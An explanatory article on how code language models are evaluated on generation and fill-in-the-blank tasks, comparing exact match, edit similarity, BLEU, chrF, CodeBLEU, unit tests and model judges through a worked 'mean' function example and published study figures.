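# Evaluating code language models on generation and fill-in-the-blank tasks: why accuracy metrics and human assessment often disagree

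## What are code models asked to do, and how is an answer marked?

A code language model predicts how a piece of source code continues, using patterns learned from a very large amount of existing code. Programmers use these models to write a function from an English description, finish the line they are typing, or fix a bug. Researchers and companies compare the models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The same code often gets different marks under different rules, and a programmer who reads it may judge it differently again. Ghosh Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2024) reviewed this work in *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* and concluded that published comparisons of models often contradict one another and hardly reflect what users experience.

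Models read and write code in tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. The word `return` may be one token, and so may a bracket or an operator, while a long variable name usually takes several. *Neural Models for Source Code Synthesis and Completion* (Niyogi, 2021) explains that programmers invent names freely, often by joining the words of a phrase, so a vocabulary of complete names grows with the amount of code. Splitting names into fragments keeps the vocabulary small and lets a model write names that weren't in its training data. Spaces need tokens too. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that adding tokens for runs of spaces let Codex, the OpenAI model that led to the GitHub Copilot assistant, represent the same code with about 30% fewer tokens.

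At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick usually involves chance, so the same request can yield a correct answer once and a wrong one the next time, and a fair marking scheme has to account for this. Fragments can also have their own kinds of errors. For example, GitHub's *The road to better completions*, an account of how the company trained a newer Copilot model, shows a completion that reads `dataet` where the code needed `dataset`.

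### The tasks

In a generation task the model writes code from a description, a function header or an issue report (a user's account of a bug or a missing feature). Chen and colleagues wrote 164 such problems by hand for HumanEval, a benchmark in the programming language Python. One of the easiest gives the model the header `def incr_list(l: list):`, a one-sentence description ("Return list with elements incremented by 1") and two worked examples. A correct answer is one line long:

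```python
return [i + 1 for i in l]
```

The largest Codex model got this right in about nine tries out of ten. On another HumanEval problem, writing a function to undo a simple scrambling of a text, it succeeded about once in two hundred tries. With one try per problem, it solved 28.8% of HumanEval. By late 2025, success rates on HumanEval had passed 95%, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025).

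Generation tasks have grown larger. Newer benchmarks require a whole class (a bundle of related functions and data) or the repair of a real bug in a large project on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Szych and Schwerk (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, had three models build a complete program that works out an evolutionary tree from raw DNA sequences. The models received 14 prompts in a single session and no starting code.

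The other tasks leave a gap in code that already exists. In a masked-token task the gap is one token, or a few, and the model has to restore it. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *CodeXGLUE*, a collection of benchmarks, give the example of a function with the description "Open the drop box." and this line in its body:

```python
self.workingArea.____()
```

The answer is `open`. A harder variant offers only `min` and `max` as candidates, so the model has to choose between them based on the surrounding code. *CodeNet* (2021), a large dataset of programs, includes a simpler version that hides one random token in a C++ program and checks whether the model's best guess, or any of its best five, matches the original.

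Even with a gap this small, the original token is a debatable standard for marking an answer. Niyogi gave a small Python model the line `sum = a ____ b`. The model put a probability of 0.73 on the multiplication sign and only 0.13 on the plus sign, which Niyogi counted as the correct answer. Only the variable's name in that line points to a plus, and all of the model's suggestions were legal Python. Niyogi did not treat the miss as a plain failure either, and suggested that a developer could pick the right operator from the model's list.

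Most editing happens in the middle of a file, with code above and below the cursor. A model that only continues text from left to right does not use the code after the cursor. *Green AI* (2026), a study of code completion, contrasts this with fill-in-the-middle, in which the model sees the code before the gap (the prefix) and after it (the suffix) and writes the missing span. Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026), who work on code editors at JetBrains, list typical uses in *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*: writing a function's body between an existing header and return statement, supplying missing arguments in a call, and generating the logic that connects two existing parts.

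Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, showed that an ordinary left-to-right model can learn to fill in missing text if its training data is rearranged. They cut a document at random into prefix, middle and suffix, move the middle to the end, and put a marker token in front of each piece. The model still learns to predict the next token, but it has read the suffix by the time it reaches the middle. They rearranged half of the documents used to train their main models, which lost none of their ordinary left-to-right ability. When someone uses the trained model, the software supplies the prefix, the suffix and the marker for the middle, and the model writes until it produces an end marker, which signals that the new code has joined up with the suffix.

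A tiny case, adapted from their paper, is a function that should return the sorted unique elements of a list `l`:

```python
def unique(l: list):
    return sorted(____)
```

The prefix runs up to the opening bracket, and the suffix is the closing bracket. The original code had `list(set(l))` in the gap, but `set(l)` works just as well because `sorted` accepts a set and returns a list. Bavarian and colleagues accept any completion that accomplishes the same goal.

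Models that are good at generating code are not always good at filling gaps in it. When GitHub built its completion model, it found that general-purpose chat models wrote good code from a description but did worse at fill-in-the-middle. They inserted code in the wrong place, repeated the code before the cursor, or overwrote the code after it. A programmer would notice any of these errors at once, even if the inserted logic was correct.

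### The ways of marking

The easiest way to mark an answer is to compare it with the reference solution, the code that a human wrote for the task. Exact match gives 1 if the answer equals the reference text and 0 otherwise. Edit similarity gives partial credit. It divides the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, then subtracts the result from one. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts the word sequences that an answer shares with the reference and penalizes answers that are too short. For single-token prediction, researchers report token accuracy, the share of tokens that a model predicts correctly. They usually supply the true preceding tokens at each step, so an early mistake does not affect the rest of the line as it would in real use.

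These scores can be computed without running the code. They are convenient for fill-in-the-blank tasks because any existing file supplies both the task and its answer key. Lu and colleagues, for example, made 10,000 line-completion tasks by picking lines at random from Python files. The drawback, shown by the `unique` example and described more generally by Chen and colleagues, is that matching cannot account for the large and complex space of programs that do the same thing as the reference.

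Their alternative was to run the code. A unit test calls a function with a known input and compares the result with the expected one. For a function that computes an average, a test might check that the input `[1, 2]` gives 1.5. In a benchmark, an answer is functionally correct if it passes all the tests for its task. HumanEval has 7.7 tests per problem on average. Chen and colleagues defended the method by arguing that programmers judge code this way themselves, since most organisations accept new code only after it has passed tests. To allow for chance in the model's output, they drew many answers to each problem and reported pass@k, the estimated probability that at least one of k sampled answers passes all the tests. *Evaluating SAP Joule for Code Generation* (2025), a test of a commercial assistant, instead took one answer per problem, because collecting many by hand was impractical,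 and reported the share of problems solved.

Fill-in-the-blank answers can also be marked by putting the model's fill back into the function and running the function's tests. Bavarian and colleagues turned the 164 HumanEval problems into several thousand such tasks by removing different spans from the solutions. They also looked at test loss, which measures how much probability a model puts on the original text. Changes in the training recipe often left the loss almost the same but made a large difference to how sampled fills did on the tests, which is a reason to prefer tests even though the loss takes less compute.

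To mark code by running it, someone has to write tests and build an isolated environment, since code of unknown quality can damage the machine that runs it. A single verdict on a large program also gives little information. In Szych and Schwerk's DNA project, one mistake in an early step would have made the final result wrong, so the models could only have scored "pass" or "fail". Szych and Schwerk therefore had the programs save intermediate results to files and wrote seven tests that check the work at several stages.

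Tests don't measure whether anyone would want to keep the code, so researchers ask people. Szych and Schwerk had developers review generated programs with a structured questionnaire, much like a code review at work. Other researchers collect ratings on a scale, ask developers which of two answers they prefer, or record whether developers accept a suggestion in their editor. These methods measure rather different things, and a programmer who dislikes a piece of code in a review might well have accepted it in the editor. The number of raters can be very small. In one study that Szych and Schwerk describe, a single master's student rated every solution from 1 to 5 for qualities such as readability and clarity of logic. They note that human evaluation is rare in this field because recruiting participants and running the sessions takes so much time.

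Some researchers therefore use a second language model as the grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of this practice, notes that a model judge can grade code without running it or comparing it with a reference solution. It can also comment on readability and usefulness, which used to require a person, though its comments may differ from what people would have said. Companies that sell completion tools tend to combine several methods. GitHub runs tests first, then uses a model judge, then holds trials with its own developers, and finally compares versions with live users. GitHub says it goes beyond tests because their results do not always match what developers prefer.

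Researchers usually measure how far two measures agree with a correlation coefficient, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's coefficient uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's uses only their ranks. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, an article on medical statistics, gives an example in which two measures put every case in the same order, so Spearman's coefficient is 1, but Pearson's is only 0.78 because the relation is curved. Either coefficient describes a whole set of answers, so it can be high even when the two measures strongly disagree about a particular answer.

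### One blank line and four fills

A small fill-in-the-middle task makes such disagreements easy to follow. The Python function `mean` should return the average of a list of numbers, and 0.0 if the list is empty. Its last line is blank:

```python
def mean(values):
    if not values:
        return 0.0
    ____
```

The reference solution for the blank is `return sum(values) / len(values)`. Suppose that four models, or four tries of one model, produce these fills:

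```python
# Fill A
return sum(values) / len(values)

# Fill B
total = sum(values)
return total / len(values)

# Fill C
return sum(values) // len(values)

# Fill D
return round(sum(values) / len(values))
```

Fill A is identical to the reference. Fill B computes the same result but first stores the sum in a temporary variable, which takes an extra line. Some programmers find that clearer and others find it fussy.

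Fill C has an extra slash. In Python, `//` means floor division, which rounds down to a whole number, so the average of `[1, 2]` comes out as 1 instead of 1.5. The mistake is easy to overlook, especially because the function gives the right answer on lists such as `[2, 4]`.

Fill D is also wrong for `[1, 2]`, where it returns 2, but its fault is easy to see. A programmer who notices the unwanted `round` can delete that one call to get the reference solution, probably faster than by typing the line from scratch.

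Which of these fills are good, and according to whom?

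## When does exact match mark a good completion wrong?

Exact match accepts Fill A and rejects the other three, including B, which is correct. Edit similarity gives partial credit, but it scores B lowest, below the broken fills.

Edit similarity is 1 − d/L, where d is the number of single-character edits and L is the length of the longer text. Fill C adds one slash to the 32-character reference, so its similarity is 1 − 1/33, or about 0.97. Fill D adds the six characters of `round(` and a closing bracket, so its similarity is 1 − 7/39, or about 0.82. Turning B into the reference takes 19 edits, and B has 46 characters including the line break, so its similarity is only 0.59. In a real file, B's second line is also indented by four spaces, and counting those lowers the score to 0.54.

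Some researchers count tokens instead of characters. Mastropaolo, Pascarella and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Code Generation Techniques*, divide the number of token edits by the number of tokens in the longer text. One minus that figure is a token-level similarity. If `//` counts as one token and the line break as none, the fills score as follows:

| Fill | Correct? | Exact match | Edit similarity, characters | Edit similarity, tokens |
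|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (same as reference) | yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B (temporary variable) | yes | 0 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| C (floor division) | no | 0 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| D (rounded result) | no | 0 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Both versions rank the harder bug to spot above the easier one, and both bugs above the correct alternative. *An Empirical Study on the Usage of BERT Models for Code Completion* (Ciniselli, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) uses edit distance to estimate the effort of turning a prediction into the code the developer wrote. That is reasonable for D, where the programmer deletes one call. It is less reasonable for C, where most of the effort goes into noticing the bug. It makes little sense for B, since nobody who accepts B would then rewrite it as A.

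### From tokens to whole completions

Token accuracy can hide the same problem. Suppose a model's first choice after `sum(values)` is `//`. The scoring program marks that token wrong and supplies the true `/`, and the model gets the remaining four tokens right, for a score of nine out of ten, or 90%. A model that would have written Fill B also loses one token, because its first choice is `total` where the reference has `return`. Once the program has supplied `return`, the most likely continuation is the reference. So a bug and a harmless preference for a temporary variable can both lower the score by ten points.

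Many completions can fail exact match even when token accuracy is high. If a model gets 95% of tokens right and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets a whole 20-token span right is about 36% (0.95^20). For a 10-token span, the chance is about 60%. To get nine out of ten 20-token spans completely right, the model would need a token accuracy of about 99.5%.

The 36% figure assumes that token errors are independent. At 95% per-token accuracy, a 20-token span contains one error on average, so the share of fully correct spans could be anywhere from zero, if every span had exactly one error, to 95%, if all the errors fell into the same few spans. Errors probably cluster, because some lines are boilerplate and others depend on a decision the model has no access to. The share for a real model is therefore likely to be above 36%, though well below 95%.

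The average also mixes easy tokens with hard ones. Ciniselli and colleagues found that their model was very good at guessing the last token of a statement, and pointed out that this token is usually a semicolon, a parenthesis or a curly bracket. If half of all tokens are like this and the model always gets them right, it can miss one in ten of the names, operators and values, which carry most of the meaning, and still score 95%. In the reference for `mean`, four of the ten tokens are brackets, and A and C differ only in one operator.

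### How many rejected answers were good?

The example of B shows that exact match can mark a good completion wrong. Researchers can find out how often this happens in practice only by reading the rejected answers.

Ciniselli and colleagues did this for RoBERTa, a model that learns by restoring hidden words. They hid parts of Java methods at three levels of difficulty. The easiest was the end of a line, up to ten tokens. The next was a construct that takes some thought, such as the condition of an `if` statement or the arguments of a call. The hardest was a whole block of one or two statements. The model restored 39% to 58% of the line endings and 7% to 9% of the blocks exactly, depending on the dataset and on whether the researchers had simplified the names in the code. Longer gaps were harder even within a line. With the last five tokens hidden, the share of exact matches, which they called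 perfect predictions, fell to between 10% and 40%.

Ciniselli and colleagues then went through 1,200 answers that had failed to match. One author judged whether each did the same thing as the original code, and a second checked those the first had called equivalent. Only 35 answers, or 3%, passed both checks. In a typical one, the developer had written `return bitmap;` and the model wrote `{return bitmap;}`. The researchers concluded that counting exact matches gave a precise picture of the model's performance.

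The 3% figure depends on how the sample was drawn. The sample had 300 answers from each of four bands of edit distance, from nearly identical to completely different, and 33 of the 35 equivalent answers came from the nearest band. So about 11% of the near misses were equivalent, compared with 2 of the other 900 answers. The 3% gives each band equal weight, whatever its true share of the model's errors, so the rate of unfair rejections would be higher for a model that makes mostly near misses.

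The same group repeated the experiment with a stronger model, T5, in *An Empirical Study on the Usage of Transformer Models for Code Completion* (2021). T5 restored 66% to 69% of line endings and just under 30% of blocks, and it predicted the single next token correctly more than 95% of the time. One author read 200 of the answers marked wrong that T5 had given with the highest confidence. Three were equivalent to the original and differed only by leaving out unnecessary brackets. Several others were wrong but looked useful, such as a call with one wrong argument. Ciniselli and colleagues added that only a study with developers could establish how useful such answers are.

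A completion like Fill B differs from the reference at its first token. Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *When Neural Code Completion Models Size up the Situation*, studied how often such completions are acceptable. They used a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, further trained on Java. It predicted 14.5% of all tokens wrongly, and they had it continue writing from each of those places. Two doctoral students with at least three years of Java experience read 383 of the resulting completions and 383 completions from randomly chosen places. The students accepted 4.2% of the completions that started with a wrong token and 46.7% of the random group.

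The students saw the original code and accepted a completion only if it did what the next ten tokens of the original did. A sensible suggestion that took the program in another direction counted as a failure, so the 4.2% measures agreement with one developer's plan. If 85.5% of tokens are right and errors are independent, ten tokens in a row should be right about 21% of the time, but the students accepted more than twice that share of the random group. Some of the gap must come from errors that cluster together and some from completions that did the same thing with different tokens, but the study does not separate the two.

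All of these figures are dated. The T5 model had 60 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of today's models, and the gaps were short. When a weak model's completion of a short gap doesn't match the reference, it is usually wrong, but a strong model that misses the reference on a longer task is more likely to have found another correct solution.

Newer figures point in that direction. Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Edit*, built a test from 500 changes that developers had made to open-source projects. A model called GPT-4.1 described each change in English, and the tested model had to carry out the description on the original file. Zhang and colleagues scored the results by exact match after tidying up the spacing and removing comments, which they call normalised match. They also had GPT-4.1 judge whether each edit was correct. GPT-5 got 44.1% by matching and 77.2% from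 the judge. The gap means that the judge accepted at least 33 of every 100 edits even though they did not match, which is 59% of all the edits that matching had rejected. The same calculation for the other models gives:

| Model making the edits | Normalised match | Accepted by model judge | Share of non-matching edits that the judge accepted (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32.0% | 56.0% | 35% |
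| Qwen3-8B after extra training | 38.8% | 68.4% | 48% |
| GPT-5-nano | 38.8% | 66.4% | 45% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.7% | 77.5% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 77.2% | 59% |

The judge is itself a language model, and nobody ran tests on these edits, so some of its approvals are surely wrong. But even if half of GPT-5's extra approvals were mistakes, about 30% of the edits that exact match rejected would still be good code, ten times the rate that Ciniselli and colleagues found for RoBERTa. The share is also higher for the stronger models in the table. The best and worst models are only 12 points apart by exact match, but 21 points apart according to the judge.

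### Where the blank falls

How often exact match marks a good completion wrong depends largely on which code is hidden. The end of a line may have only one sensible answer, while a function body can be written in many ways. The marker for the gap can matter too. RoBERTa's usual training uses one marker per hidden token, which reveals the length of the answer. Ciniselli and colleagues used a single marker for the whole gap, because an editor cannot know how much the programmer is about to type.

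The simplest way to make a blank is to cut the code at random characters, which produces some strange blanks. For *SynthCoder*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2025) had three experienced engineers review 4,000 blanks in Java and Python code, half of them cut at random and half along the structure of the code. About 46% started or ended in the middle of a name or some other unit that programmers type in one go. Only 41% of the Java blanks and 44% of the Python blanks looked normal. Yu and colleagues were studying how people prepare training data, but they saw the same fault in the benchmark ExecRepoBench, where one blank cuts through the words `class` and `object`. A model that writes the whole word `class` at that point repeats a letter and fails.

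A benchmark can avoid cutting words in half by choosing blanks that follow the structure of the code. A parser, which analyzes that structure, represents code as a syntax tree where functions contain statements and statements contain expressions. The benchmark can then hide one branch of the tree. Yu and colleagues found that this creates smaller problems. If the blank covers the parameters of a Python function, for example, the colon at the end of the line remains after the blank. A programmer who has just typed the function's name would expect the tool to finish the line, including the colon, but a model that does so duplicates the colon.

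In *Evaluation of LLMs on Syntax-Aware Code Fill-in-the-Middle Tasks*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used syntax trees to build SAFIM, a benchmark of 17,720 blanks. Each blank is a block that does the main work of an algorithm, the condition of an `if` or a loop, or a call to a function from a widely used library. They kept a block only if some test failed without it, which excludes code such as logging statements. They kept a condition only if replacing it with a fixed value changed the test results.

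Gong and colleagues could mark 98.25% of the blanks by running tests, so an equivalent to Fill B would pass. Library calls are harder to run because they may depend on outside services or change something on the machine, so Gong and colleagues compare these with the original call instead. The comparison ignores the order of named arguments, so `func(a, b=1, c=2)` matches `func(a, c=2, b=1)`. A call to a different function would still be marked wrong, even if it did the same job.

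Gong and colleagues mark only about 310 library calls by matching, but they average the three kinds of blank equally, so matching carries a third of the weight in each model's overall score. CodeGen-16B beat InCoder-6B on blocks (25.9% to 25.2%) and on conditions (35.7% to 28.2%), both marked by tests. InCoder-6B won on library calls by 48.1% to 31.3%, which put it ahead overall. InCoder may really be better with libraries, but a reader who sees only the average would not know that its lead depends on the one part without tests.

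Blanks in a benchmark should also resemble the gaps that programmers leave. Ciniselli and colleagues, like Hellendoorn and colleagues before them, listed the mismatch among the weaknesses of artificial masking, since developers don't always write code from top to bottom. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Codev-Bench*, used data from a commercial completion tool for comparison. The tool completed an entire line in 49% of cases and part of a line in another 32%. So most real completions are short, and exact match has worked best on short completions. But 9% were single-line comments, which unit tests can't mark, and exact match will reject nearly every rewording of a comment.

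Pan and colleagues used these proportions to choose the blanks in their benchmark. They take code from recent projects that already have tests, remove a piece such as the body of a function, and run the tests again. If the tests fail, the piece becomes a blank, and a model fills it correctly if its code makes the tests pass.

Even when a blank is realistic and its tests are good, the surrounding code may not contain enough information to determine what belongs there. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion*, cite an earlier finding that developers often reject completions because the surrounding code does not show what they want. Niyogi's `sum = a ____ b` was a mild case because the variable's name gave a hint. Elsewhere the missing line might filter out negative numbers or sort the list. Both would be good code, but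 the reference contains only the one its developer needed.

Their answer is to add a written instruction to each blank. They did this for 312 blanks in HumanEval functions and 256 in real projects, all from two existing benchmarks. GPT-4.1 drafted the instructions, two of the researchers corrected those that were unclear or unnatural, and the answers were checked with unit tests. With the instructions, two models of around seven billion parameters solved an average of 87.8% of the HumanEval blanks but 14.7% of the blanks from real projects. Extra training in following such instructions raised these figures to 94.7% and 20.7%. The scores on real projects may be low because the models saw just 20 lines of code on either side of the gap, or because code in a large project often depends on definitions in other files.

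### Good code in the wrong format

Some completions fail because the model has written the right code in the wrong form. Suppose a model fills the blank in `mean` correctly but first repeats the line above it:

```python
return 0.0
return sum(values) / len(values)
```

The function now returns 0.0 for every list, so it fails the tests as well as exact match, even though the completion contains the right formula. The completion's edit similarity, counting indentation, is 0.68, again higher than that of the correct Fill B.

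In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem while building an editor extension that shows developers completions from two models at once. Many of the models were chat models, which GitHub had found weak at filling gaps. They tested nine models on 1,640 gaps in HumanEval functions, marking each answer with unit tests. At first they gave each model the prefix and suffix and asked for the middle. The great majority of the errors were wrong formatting or duplicated code rather than faulty logic. In one case GPT-4o mini repeated code that was already there, producing the line `balance = balance += op`, which is not legal Python.

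They then told the model to start by repeating a bit of the prefix and end by repeating a bit of the suffix, instead of forbidding repetition. A program finds the repeated parts and cuts them off. This suits chat models better because they can write a natural-looking snippet. With the models themselves unchanged, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 56.1% to 73.0%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 7.4% to 49.0%.

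The new request helped in 93% of the combinations of model and prompt layout tested. Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of the exceptions, falling from 62.0% to 56.1% in the layout that gives the prefix first. It ranked first of nine models under the old request and fifth under the new one, while Claude moved from third to first. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may need less help, but anyone comparing models on gap-filling still has to choose a request, and that choice can change which model ranks first.

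Gong and colleagues found a similar problem with the opposite fault, models that don't stop when the block is complete. CodeLLaMa-13B often wrote the requested block and then kept generating code. Without trimming, its output passed 16.4% of the block tasks, and 65% of the programs failed to compile or run. They then wrote a program that repeatedly removes the last line of an answer until what remains is one complete block and the code around it keeps its original structure. Trimming raised CodeLLaMa's pass rate to 41.4%, while InCoder-6B, whose training included filling gaps throughout, rose only from 21.8% to 25.2%. Trimming therefore reversed the ranking of the two models. CodeLLaMa's 41.4% also depended on putting the suffix first in the prompt. With the prefix first, it passed 10.2%.

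These zeros are probably fair for someone choosing a finished product. A developer who sees a duplicated line on the screen won't care that the formula beneath it was correct, and Pan and colleagues list wrong indentation, repeated context and failure to stop among the common faults in completion tools. For someone who wants to know how well a model can program, the zeros are misleading, because a few lines of extra code can remove the fault. It is often unclear whether a published score measures the quality of the finished product or the model's programming ability.

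### The case for matching

Despite these faults, exact match is still widely used, for decent reasons. It needs no tests, it can score comments and calls to outside services, and it takes almost no time. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues say that evaluating a change to their editing system on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues with tests, costs around $200 and takes several hours per run.

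Exact match also errs mostly by rejecting good answers. An answer that equals the reference is as good as the reference, but one that differs may be good or bad. If the reference is sound, the share of good answers is therefore at least as high as the share of exact matches. We learn a lot about a model from a 90% match rate, but very little from GPT-5's 44% on the editing test about how good the other 56% of its answers are.

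A lower bound on accuracy may be enough to rank models if it falls short by about the same amount for each. Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence for this. They put four of the editing models from the table above, all except GPT-5, into a larger bug-repair system and measured how many SWE-bench issues it resolved with each. The system resolved 68.5% with the plain Qwen3-8B, 69.9% with the trained version, 70.0% with GPT-5-nano and 72.0% with GPT-5-mini. Across these four, the model judge's scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with the resolve rates. For normalised match, the published numbers give about 0.92.

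Both figures rest on four data points, and the resolve rates span only 3.5 percentage points, so the figures only weakly support any general rule. Matching ties the trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-5-nano, which is about right because their resolve rates differ by a tenth of a point. The judge puts the trained Qwen3-8B two points ahead, although it resolved slightly fewer issues. On this small sample, matching and the more expensive judge both identified the best and worst models.

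Zhang and colleagues also used normalised match as a reward to train Qwen3-8B. Such a reward can work even if it misses many good answers, as long as it rarely goes to bad ones. They had the model produce several versions of each edit and rewarded it for each one that matched the reference. Much of the good code it wrote must have gone unrewarded, but training still raised the share of its edits that the judge accepted from 56.0% to 68.4%, and the share of issues the repair system resolved by 1.4 percentage points.

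Researchers who build completion models tend to use tests where they have them and matching elsewhere. Yu and colleagues scored their models by exact match and edit similarity on two benchmarks and by unit tests on a third. But when they collected their model's own wrong answers to train it on what to avoid, they discarded any with a very high BLEU similarity to the reference, reasoning that a near miss can still save a developer some typing.

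## Do text-similarity scores agree with programmers?

Text-similarity scores usually rank the better of two models higher when one is much stronger, but they are far less reliable for judging a single answer or comparing models of similar strength. They give partial credit, so they should match programmers' opinions more closely than exact match does. However, in one case two models tied on BLEU, the best-known similarity score, although programmers rated them 20 points apart on a 100-point scale.

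### How BLEU and chrF work

*Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) bases its score on n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens, usually with n from 1 to 4. For each n, precision is the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference.

Fill C, the `mean` completion with the extra slash, has ten tokens, and nine of them are in the reference. Seven of its nine pairs of neighbouring tokens are in the reference, because the other two contain the wrong operator. Five of its eight runs of three tokens are in the reference, and three of its seven runs of four.

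Precision alone can be high for a bad answer. An answer that repeats the word `values` ten times would have perfect single-token precision, so BLEU counts an n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. This is called clipping, and it lowers the repetitive answer's precision to two out of ten. A very short answer can also score too high. Every n-gram in `return sum(values)` occurs in the reference, although the code returns the total instead of the average. BLEU therefore multiplies the score of a short answer by a length penalty, e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the answer. Here the penalty is e^(1 − 10/5), or about 0.37. Answers at least as long as the reference are not penalized.

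The full score combines the penalty (BP) with the four precisions:

```
BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)
```

For Fill C this is (9/10 × 7/9 × 5/8 × 3/7)^(1/4), or about 0.66. Many papers multiply the result by 100.

Because the formula multiplies the precisions, a single zero makes the whole score zero. In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev and Sokolov (2022) give the example of an answer that matches a seven-token reference except at the fourth token. The two share no run of four tokens, so the score is 0. Smoothing methods reduce this problem, but different programs use different ones. The problem is also smaller over a whole benchmark, because BLEU pools the counts from all answers before it divides.

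The score chrF applies the same idea to characters. It ignores spaces, uses runs of one to six characters, and measures recall as well as precision. Recall is the share of the reference's runs that the answer contains. With P and R as the averages over the six lengths, the formula is:

```
chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)
```

chrF is usually computed with β = 2, which gives recall more weight than precision. A nearly correct name, such as `value` for `values`, earns most of the credit under chrF and none under BLEU.

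Both scores put the four fills in much the same order as edit similarity did:

| Fill | Correct? | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (same as reference) | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B (temporary variable) | yes | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| C (floor division) | no | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| D (rounded result) | no | 0.67 | 0.86 |

### Adapting BLEU to code

Code has a strict structure that BLEU ignores. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, tried to repair this with a weighted sum of four parts:

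```
CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × BLEU_weight + γ × Match_ast + δ × Match_df
```

BLEU_weight compares only single tokens and counts the language's keywords, such as `return`, five times as much as other tokens. Match_ast is the share of the reference's syntax subtrees that also occur in the answer's syntax tree. Ren and colleagues first remove the leaves of both trees so that variable names don't matter. Match_df is the corresponding share for data flow, a graph that records which variable each value comes from.

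The CodeBLEU paper illustrates the metric's data-flow part with a function that should return `y` but returns `x`. The function scores 95 out of 100 on BLEU and its syntax tree is identical to the reference's, so only the data flow shows the bug. In another example, a correct function that differs from the reference in the name of one variable scores 12 to 16 points higher on CodeBLEU than on BLEU, depending on which of the paper's two sets of figures is used.

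The structural parts do not help with the fills for `mean`. An operator is a leaf of the tree, and the comparison drops the leaves, so Fill C has the same tree as the reference. Its data flow is the same too. With the weights Ren and colleagues recommend (0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4), C scores about 0.96. Fill B loses marks on both structural parts because it has an extra statement and an extra variable. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2023), in *CodeBERTScore*, make the general point that correct programs can have different trees and data flow.

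Eghbali and Pradel changed BLEU in a simpler way in *CrystalBLEU* (2022). Unrelated programs in the same language share many n-grams, such as a closing bracket followed by a semicolon, just because of the language's syntax and conventions. CrystalBLEU ignores the most common n-grams (500 of them, according to Zhou and colleagues) and otherwise works like BLEU. Eghbali and Pradel report that it separates similar from dissimilar code 1.9 to 4.5 times more effectively than BLEU and an earlier variant for code.

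That figure is hard to interpret. Naik (2024), in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, describes the measure as the score of pairs that do the same thing divided by the score of pairs that don't. Zhou and colleagues had noticed that raising the scores to a power can inflate this ratio. If equivalent pairs score 0.8 and the others 0.4, the ratio is 2. Squaring every score makes it 4 without changing the order of the pairs.

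### High correlations from a handful of systems

Ren and colleagues also compared CodeBLEU with human judgement. They used three tasks: writing Java methods from a description, translating Java into the language C#, and fixing bugs in Java methods. Ten programmers rated the output of each system on 50 inputs, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The researchers then calculated the Pearson correlation between each system's average rating and its score:

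| Task | Systems | BLEU | Exact match | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing methods | 4 | 0.967 | 0.912 | 0.977 |
| Translation | 4 | 0.940 | 0.968 | 0.970 |
| Bug fixing | 3 | 0.923 | 0.999 | 0.979 |

These correlations are all high, and CodeBLEU beats BLEU on every task. But each was calculated from only three or four points, and one of the four translation "systems" was human programmers. For a correlation of 0.970 from four points, the standard formula gives a 95% range of roughly 0.13 to 0.999, and it can't give a range for three points. A gap of 0.01 to 0.06 between two metrics could easily be chance. Ren and colleagues also chose their recommended weights using these same human ratings, which gives CodeBLEU a slight advantage.

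In the bug-fixing row, the weakest system had a BLEU score of 90 but an average human rating of 1.4 out of 5, and it produced the exact fix only 3% of the time. A buggy method and its corrected version share nearly all their tokens, so a system that changes almost nothing scores very well. BLEU still ranked the three systems in the same order as the human ratings did, which is enough for the two to correlate.

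Tran, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?*, had already found much weaker agreement for single answers. They ran older statistical translation models on 34,209 methods that developers had translated by hand from Java to C#, and sampled 375 methods per model. A developer compared each sampled translation with the original and the human version and scored how well it preserved the meaning. Across single methods, BLEU's correlation with these scores was 0.583.

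Their examples show why it was not higher. In one, the model split a call in two with a misplaced brace, so the code did not compile, but BLEU was still 0.673. BLEU also lowered the score of correct translations that renamed a variable consistently or added an optional `this`. Nor does BLEU account for the order of longer blocks. If the reference is A B C D, the answers A B E C D and C D E A B get the same score. If A B opens a file, E reads it and C D closes it, the first answer works, but the second closes the file before opening it.

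Tran and colleagues proposed a metric, RUBY, which compares the two programs' dependence graphs (maps of which statements rely on which). If it cannot build those, it compares syntax trees, and failing that, the text. RUBY reached 0.775 on their data. However, the human scores were quick judgements, averaging a little over a minute per translation (2,250 translations in about 45 hours).

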